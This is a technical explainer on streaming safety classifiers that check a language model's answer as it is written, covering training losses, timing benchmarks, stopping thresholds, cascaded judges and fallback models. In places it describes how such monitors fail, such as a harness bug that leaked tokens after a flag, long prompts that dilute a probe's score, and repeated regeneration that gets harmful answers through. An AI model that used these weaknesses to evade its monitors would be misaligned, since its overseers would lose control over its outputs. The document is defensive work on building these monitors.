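The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot. They added the judge because some models will turn almost any opening into a harmful answer, so rollouts alone would mark harmless tokens as harmful. Training minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct label) over all tokens, plus a similar term for the type of harm.

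The book-club opening fails the first condition, since only 38% of its completions name the culprit. If the model then writes "and the culprit is", 15 of 16 completions (94%) name the culprit. This longer prefix meets the first condition but not the second, because the name is still missing, so its target is "safe" for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.94 for StreamGuard. Even a perfect boundary detector could react only once the name had begun to appear, and the rule of two tokens in a row would delay it by one more, which is too late to prevent a spoiler. One or two extra tokens would hardly matter with several pages of dangerous instructions.

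The 85% rule allows for some recovery. A token keeps the label "safe" if more than 15% of the completions end acceptably, even when the judge finds the existing text unsafe. After the boundary, however, even a full apology is labeled "unsafe".

Marking boundaries this way takes a great deal of computation, and there are cheaper ways to locate harmful text. For SCM, Li and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences and then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. They trained SCM on these labels and on labels for whole answers, with an extra term to keep the two consistent:

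−log(1 − a + a × b)

Here a is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and b is the highest score of any token in it. The term is large when a is high and b is low, because a harmful answer should contain at least one harmful token. For a = 0.9, the term falls from 1.66 to 0.09 as b rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no token labels. It starts with a classifier for complete answers and uses a *sparse autoencoder* to separate the classifier's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. It then picks about 32 features that are more active on unsafe text than on safe text. At each token, it adds up the strengths of these features, giving more weight to those that best separate the two kinds of text, and stops the answer if the total is too high.

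NExT-Guard averaged an F1 score of 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best competing streaming method. The whole advantage came from one set, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the competing method scored 63.7. The competing method averaged slightly higher across the other two sets.

### Making false alarms expensive

A system can't take back a stop once the user has seen the answer break off. If a classifier gives a false alarm at the 20th token of a harmless answer, the user loses the rest, however low the later scores would have been. An ordinary loss treats that alarm as one mistake among many correct scores. Sharma and colleagues therefore train on the highest score so far:

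p(t) = max(s(1), s(2), …, s(t))

Here s(t) is the classifier's score at token t. With this *running maximum*, a false alarm at the 20th token raises p for the rest of the answer and adds to the loss at every remaining token.

The running maximum makes training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives any correction. Sharma and colleagues phase it in by using a mixture:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

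The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

The running maximum also lowers the best score for an opening that harmful and harmless answers share. Suppose the book-club opening takes up the first 20 of 100 tokens in both answers, and the classifier's score jumps to nearly 100% as soon as the spoiler begins. A high score q for the opening reduces the loss on 20 tokens of the answer with the spoiler. In the other answer, it increases the loss on all 100 tokens, since the maximum never comes down again. The total is:

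−20 × log q − 100 × log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 20/120, or 17%, well below the 50% that the ordinary loss would give.

Cunningham and colleagues think the score should be lower still. They imagine two texts with the same harmless prefix, one of which turns harmful while the other stays harmless. An ordinary loss pushes the score to 0.5 all the way through the prefix, although nothing in it is harmful. To avoid this, they give each token a weight that grows with its score:

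loss = sum of w(t) × cross-entropy(t), where w(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Here z is the raw score, where 0 means 50%, 3 means 95% and −3 means 5%. Cunningham and colleagues average it over the last 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger a stop.

Suppose the opening of the answer with the spoiler has a z of −3 for 20 tokens, and the rest has a z of 5 for 80 tokens. The opening then gets less than a ten-thousandth of the total weight, so the classifier can score it as harmless with almost no penalty. But in a harmless answer where 99 tokens have a z of −3 and one has a z of 3, that one token gets 80% of the weight, compared with 1% in an ordinary average.

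A score of 0.5 for the shared prefix is an accurate forecast, since half of the texts with that prefix turned harmful, but it is wrong as a judgment of the text so far. The weighted loss therefore teaches something close to boundary detection, without anyone having to mark the boundaries. The drawback is that it does little to train the classifier to warn before the harmful text begins.

Cunningham and colleagues used the weighted loss to train a probe on the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The weighting and the averaging each reduced the number of harmful answers that got through, and the two together worked best. The combination also worked better than the running maximum, but that comparison covers only probes, while Sharma and colleagues had used the running maximum to train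 a whole language model as a classifier. The test also counted a harmful answer as caught if the probe flagged it at any point, even at the last token, so it doesn't show whether the flags came early enough.

### How often the classifiers stop in time

The Qwen team built a timing test from 813 harmful answers. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each one. The first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged fell inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of the answers.

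Kavumba and colleagues used the same answers to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream. They counted a stop as *on time* if it came by the end of the marked sentence and *late* if it came afterwards. The false alarms in the table come from a separate set of harmless answers that share many words with dangerous requests. All the classifiers have eight billion parameters.

| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
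|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, mean of rollouts | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, worst rollout | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, best rollout | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| StreamGuard, mean, rollouts from Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard, mean, rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

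The standard version of StreamGuard, which uses the mean, stopped about 22 more answers on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream and missed about 24 fewer. Forecasting may not be the reason, because the two classifiers also began as different language models and learned from different data. Changing the models used for the rollouts also made a larger difference than switching between the two systems. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the answers on time with rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone, compared with 85.9% with rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone. This may be because Qwen2.5 7B returned to safe text more often, which would have lowered the targets for early prefixes.

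How the rollouts are summarized also affects what the classifier learns. If one completion in ten is harmful, the worst of 16 rollouts will be harmful 81% of the time, so a classifier trained on the worst case learns to flag many fairly safe prefixes. If nine in ten are harmful, the best of 16 will be harmless 81% of the time, so a classifier trained on the best case learns to flag a prefix only when harm is almost certain.

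Training on the worst case raised on-time stops by 2.5 percentage points and false alarms by 2.3. That is a bad tradeoff for a chat product, where harmless answers greatly outnumber harmful ones. Training on the best case was a worse tradeoff, because it lowered on-time stops by ten points and false alarms by only 0.4.

In these results, the larger classifier raised fewer false alarms but was no better at stopping answers on time. The StreamGuard with one billion parameters stopped 92.9% of the answers on time, slightly more than the one with eight billion, but it raised false alarms on 6.3% of the harmless answers, compared with 4.5% for the larger one.

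### What the timing test leaves out

All 813 answers are unsafe, and in 91% of them the marked sentence is the first one. A program that stopped every answer at its first word would therefore always count as on time. The separate false-alarm test would catch such a program, but the timing test can't show whether an early warning was well founded or a lucky guess.

The test is also a weak measure of forecasting, because most of the answers contain almost no text before the harm begins. Only about 73 of the 813 have a complete sentence before it. For the other 740 or so, forecasting harm is nearly the same task as detecting where it starts, and both kinds of classifier have access to the user's request, which may be enough for a good guess. The Qwen team also left out answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the remaining boundaries are probably clearer than usual.

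The set contains no late recoveries, which are answers that begin to comply with a harmful request but end acceptably, so the test can't measure how often a classifier would cut off an answer that was about to turn into a refusal. The false-alarm test uses harmless answers to measure whether a classifier overreacts to alarming words. Ordinary samples would supply few recoveries, judging by how rarely Howard and colleagues found a refusal after a willing opening. Researchers could instead collect prefixes that sound harmful, have the guarded model complete each one many times, and count how many of the good endings the classifier would have prevented.

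Fang and colleagues tested timing more precisely by having annotators mark the individual unsafe tokens in 300 answers, chosen because their unsafe parts were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM both tended to stop before the first marked token, while NExT-Guard's stopping points closely matched the marked ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM react to single keywords.

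That may be right, since a boundary detector shouldn't stop before the boundary. But these answers all went on to contain harmful text, so the early stops did no harm here, and a forecaster should get credit for them. Fang and colleagues also compared the overall spread of the classifier's stopping points with the spread of the marked points. The two can match even if the classifier stops too early in some answers and too late in others.

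### How much the user has already read

Li and colleagues report that SCM read only the first 18% of a harmful answer on average before stopping it. The harmful answers in their dataset average about 416 words, so a typical user would have seen roughly 75 words by then. Those words might contain only an introduction, or they might include the one fact the user wanted.

Sharma and colleagues checked this directly for an improved version of their 2025 system, which blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information. When the output classifier stopped an answer, they cut the text at the token where the score first passed the threshold, leaving what a user would have seen. They then used a language model to compare each fragment with an answer from a model without safeguards. It classified 117 fragments as harmful, so the system had stopped too late in 1.17% of all attempts.

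This is a good result, but the 1.17% is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including many that a separate classifier blocked on reading the request, before the model wrote anything. The share of late stops must be higher among the answers that the output classifier stopped. There were also about a third as many late stops as attempts that the system failed to block at all (roughly 330), so a developer who counted only missed answers would overlook a good part of the problem.

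The software around the classifier can cause delays too. During an earlier test of Sharma and colleagues' system, a bug in this software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester seemed to have completely defeated the safeguards until the researchers found the bug. The classifiers themselves are usually fast enough. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than Llama 3 8B needs to write a token.

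Detection is slower in reasoning text. The Qwen team tested Qwen3Guard-Stream on 569 answers that included the model's reasoning, and it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. They attribute the difficulty to the reasoning's informal, unstructured style. Streaming did not reduce accuracy, though. On a related set of reasoning answers, the streaming classifier with four billion parameters had an F1 score of 85.4, slightly above the 84.0 of the version that reads the complete text.

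If the user can't see the reasoning, a classifier that flags it late does little harm, as long as the flag comes before the visible answer. Flagging it early may do more harm. Chan and colleagues found that unsafe-sounding reasoning sometimes leads to a refusal, and a classifier that stops the model at the first unsafe sentence of its reasoning would cut off those refusals too.

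## Choosing to stop, wait, check again or go back

A classifier may estimate that an unfinished answer has a 30% chance of ending badly, but the system still has to decide what to do. The right choice depends on how much harm the answer could do, how much the user would lose if a good answer were stopped, and whether the system can hold the text back while it gathers more evidence.

### The stopping threshold

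Let p be the probability that the answer ends badly if the model goes on writing, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of a wrongful stop. Continuing costs pH on average. Stopping costs (1 − p)C, because a stop is a mistake only if the answer would have ended acceptably. Stopping is therefore better when:

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful stop (C = 1 and H = 9), the threshold is 10%. Just above that threshold, the system stops about nine good answers for every bad one, which is the right choice under this weighting. StreamGuard's cutoff of 50% makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

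H should include only the harm that stopping can still prevent. If the user has already read two-thirds of a harmful answer, and the harm is spread evenly through it, H falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises to 25%.

The rule also needs a probability that is accurate for real traffic. Suppose a developer trained a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and it gives an answer a 90% probability of being harmful. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, the real probability is 0.9%. The classifier's score would have to reach 99.1% for the real probability to reach 10%.

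The rarity of harm also explains why Google gave false alarms more weight than missed attacks when setting a threshold for its Gemini probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. To set the threshold, the team gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. Because the weights apply to rates rather than to individual errors, if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts about as much as 100 false alarms.

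### What waiting is worth

The system can often let the model write another sentence before it decides. Suppose that the next sentence will reveal how the answer ends, and that in a bad answer this sentence does harm h. Waiting then costs ph on average, and stopping immediately is better only when:

p > C / (C + h)

This is the earlier rule with h in place of H, so only the harm done during the wait counts. With C = 1, the threshold is 10% if the next sentence does all the harm (h = 9) and 50% if h = 1. If the system can hold the sentence back, h is zero and the delay is the only reason to stop before reading it. Waiting is less useful when the next sentence will resolve little uncertainty, and useless when it couldn't change the decision.

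Waiting usually does little harm when the error is a wrong sum. A user who reads that the tickets cost £37 will see the correction to £47 a moment later, so h is close to zero unless another program has already charged the £37.

With dangerous instructions, the reader keeps whatever each sentence reveals. If a total harm of 9 is spread evenly over 20 sentences, each sentence causes 0.45, and the threshold for stopping now is 69%. If all the harm comes from one fact in the next sentence, the threshold is 10%. A system can seldom distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to hold such text back.

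If an agent writes a command to delete a database, the harm happens only when the command runs. The best time to check is therefore after the agent finishes writing the command and before the software runs it, when the judge can read the whole command and still prevent the harm.

### How false alarms add up

Waiting usually means checking again, which adds to the false alarms described in the previous section. If each of n checks has an independent chance a of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

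1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, a classifier that checks 500 tokens would flag 39% of harmless answers. To keep the total at 1%, the rate would have to be only 0.002% per token.

In practice, errors cluster because consecutive checks read almost the same text. A harmless answer about poisonous garden plants may look suspicious for a whole paragraph. If false alarms come in runs of 20 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token means that only about 2.5% of harmless answers are flagged.

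Requiring consecutive alarms also helps less when errors are correlated. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce the 39% to about 0.05%, but the rule does almost nothing to filter out a run of 20 false alarms.

Smoothing has a similar weakness, and it delays true alarms. With the 16-token average that Cunningham and colleagues use in training, 15 raw scores of −3 and one stray 8 average −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of only 9%. But if a harmful passage begins and the scores jump from −3 to 5, the average takes seven tokens to pass 50%. In use, the system replaces this average with a running one, which needs to store only a single number:

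new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds to new tokens.

Kramár and colleagues' results show how much the choice of average matters in long texts. They added whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens, and hid requests for help with attacks in similarly long prompts.

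| How the probe combines its token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The average of all tokens missed nearly every attack because the harmless code outweighed it. The running average gave half its weight to the latest token, so it smoothed very little, and its false alarms rose more than tenfold. The ten-token version did well on both missed attacks and false alarms, but it also used a more complex probe, so the longer average may not be the only reason.

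### A threshold that allows for every check

A developer can also set a limit on the total false-alarm rate, however many checks it runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents and works with any judge that scores each action.

Part of the method works with any kind of alarm score. The developer collects past runs that succeeded, notes the highest alarm score each one reached, and sets the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it. A run triggers an alarm only if its highest score is above the threshold, so this limits false alarms across all the checks in a run. It also allows for correlated errors, since the past runs contain them.

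With a small sample, the threshold could be too low by chance. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore raise it enough that the false-alarm rate is at most α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For this they need a minimum number of successful runs:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, 59 successful runs are enough. A false-alarm limit of 0.05% would take 5,990.

The method also specifies a good alarm score, which compares how probable the judge's scores so far are in failing and in successful runs:

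M = Pr(scores so far | the run fails) / Pr(scores so far | the run succeeds)

M starts at 1. In runs that succeed it is a martingale, like V, and it can never be negative. A result called Ville's inequality then gives:

Pr(M ever reaches 1/α | the run succeeds) ≤ α

A gambler in a fair game shows why. The gambler starts with £1, can't borrow, and will leave on reaching £20. On average, the gambler can't end with more than £1, so the chance of reaching £20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts and however the rounds depend on each other. A system can therefore check M after every action, stop whenever M reaches 20, and still stop at most 5% of successful runs.

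Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step. It estimates g, the chance of success given the scores so far. If π is the share of all runs that succeed, then:

M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Suppose 80% of runs succeed. If g falls to 20%, M is 16 and the run continues. If g falls to 15%, M is 23 and the system stops the run. Because this M is only an estimate, the actual threshold is set from past runs instead of at 1/α.

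A limit on false alarms can lead to very different decisions from the cost rule. In this example, the test stops a run only when its chance of failure reaches 83%. Under the cost rule with C = 1 and H = 9, the agent would not start at all, because one run in five fails. The test therefore suits tasks where failure mainly wastes computation. For dangerous tasks, Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer can reverse the method and limit the share of failures it misses.

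On six datasets with three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives tested. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, a modest saving for the accuracy lost. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble past ones, which is reasonable for routine tasks but not when users are trying to get past a safety check.

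### Asking a stronger judge

When an alarm goes off, the system can ask a better classifier before it stops the answer. In Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system, a probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a small Claude model scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

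In a December 2025 test on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in 100 of the probe's alarms led to a refusal. Most of the false alarms took only a little computation, though a probe with so many would be useless by itself.

The average check uses the probe's compute plus 5.5% of the classifier's. An earlier version used a language model for the first check. That model used about a third as much compute as the classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average check used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the classifier's compute. A probe uses almost none, so the average falls to about 0.055, or about an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

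A stronger judge can check only what the probe passes on, so the probe's threshold has to be low. The two judges should also make different mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than another language model's scores did, and combining the classifier with the probe blocked more attacks than combining it with that other model.

Google's system uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It lets prompts with very low scores through, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. Beyond some point, sending Gemini more prompts made the results worse. The probe was usually right at extreme scores, so a second opinion was less likely to improve the decision there. Kramár and colleagues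 tested this only on prompts, not on answers in progress. Google has since used their findings to put probes into its Gemini products.

### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic's published refusal rates have fallen a long way since its 2025 prototype, but its researchers measured them in different ways.

| System | What they measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Share of traffic refused | About 44% |
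| 2025 successor | Increase in refusals on Claude.ai traffic | 0.38% |
| 2025 design, as rebuilt for the 2026 comparison | Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% |
| 2026 system | Share of production traffic flagged | 0.05% |

Sharma and colleagues built the prototype to resist attacks and accepted that it would refuse many requests. Their successor system was the first of these that a company could plausibly use with ordinary customers.

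The more than sevenfold drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the comparable drop is only about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses 3.5% as much computation as the older design.

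A developer can get almost any refusal rate by moving the threshold, so the rate means little without a measure of how much harmful content gets through. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. This is encouraging, but a single discovery is too few for a precise comparison.

These rates also don't measure wrongful stops, because some of the refused requests were presumably harmful and a system can refuse before the model has written anything. Still, 0.05% is a demanding standard for a streaming classifier. To meet it, a classifier that checks 500 tokens per answer could raise a false alarm on only about one token in a million, assuming independent errors.

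### Holding text back

Cloud providers let developers choose whether to show text before or after checking it. By default, the system described in Microsoft's *Content filtering* collects a chunk of the answer, checks it and then releases it. With the *asynchronous filter*, each token goes straight to the user while the check runs in the background. If the filter finds a violation, it ends the answer. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, so the user may already have read up to roughly 170 more words. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the first words of the song arrive before the filter ends the answer.

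Microsoft can't take those words back, so it advises developers to build software that removes or covers them on the user's screen. Microsoft's newer guide, *Content streaming*, recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing. This fits the rule for waiting, since a bad sentence usually does less harm in a programmer's draft than in advice to a bank's customer.

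Amazon's cloud service also holds text back by default. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, this adds some delay but improves accuracy. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, which developers can lengthen. A 2,000-character answer needs 40 checks at the default interval, or two at an interval of 1,000 characters. Longer chunks give the filter more context and fewer chances for a false alarm. But if the model writes 200 characters a second, the user waits five seconds for each 1,000-character chunk.

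Holding back a sentence or two is enough to catch a correction the model makes immediately. If the correction comes three paragraphs later, the system would have to hold back the whole answer to catch it.

Judging only the finished answer removes the need for a forecast and replaces hundreds of checks with one. Li and colleagues' results showed that this can greatly reduce false alarms. The disadvantages are the wait and the computation used to finish bad answers. This approach suits emails, reports and background jobs better than chat.

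Microsoft's filter handles answers this way when the developer turns streaming off. The *Content filtering overview* says a blocked answer then normally comes back empty, though part of a long one occasionally gets through. It also warns that if the filter is down or too slow, the answer arrives unchecked, with an error message that the developer's software must check for. The developer's threshold has no effect during such a failure.

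### Going back

A system that has held text back can also discard the bad part and try again. The models that Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained did this themselves with a reset token. An outside program can also do it by returning to an earlier point and sampling a new continuation. An agent can go back only if its actions are reversible, so it can restore an edited file but can't unsend an email.

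Suppose that an answer has a 30% chance of ending badly, a fresh attempt has a 2% chance, and starting again costs R in delay and computation. With C = 1 and H = 9, the average costs are:

- continuing: 0.3 × 9 = 2.7
- stopping: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- starting again: R + 0.02 × 9 = R + 0.18

Starting again is the best of these options if R is below 0.52, but it helps only if the bad start was partly due to chance. If the request tends to produce bad answers, the next attempt will probably be no better. For example, Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal.

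Repeated attempts can also get a harmful answer past the classifier. If every answer to a request is harmful and the classifier has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 40%. A system that regenerates answers therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier stops an answer partway through, the service can pass the request to a different Claude model, called a fallback model. If the answer is streaming, the text already sent stays in place and the fallback model continues from it. Otherwise, the service drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again. If no fallback is used, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text and remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal before continuing the conversation.

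When a classifier flags a streamed answer and a fallback model continues it, the fallback model has to build on the flagged text, which another model wrote. Whether the answer ends well then depends on how well the fallback model recovers from that opening. Starting over avoids this problem, but it is a poor option once the user has seen the text.

A fallback also makes a wrongful stop less serious, because the user still gets an answer. If C falls from 1 to 0.2 while H stays at 9, the stopping threshold falls from 10% to about 2%. H may also be lower for the fallback model. Anthropic sets safeguards by each model's capability, so in some categories a less capable model is allowed to answer requests that a stronger one is not.

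Developers can still pay for wrongful stops. Anthropic says harmless work can trigger its classifiers, including work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. If a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in three categories where it has measured few false alarms, which include biology but not cybersecurity. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the developer pays for the input and the text already written, whatever the category. A false alarm can also affect later answers, because the service usually sends new requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a fallback.
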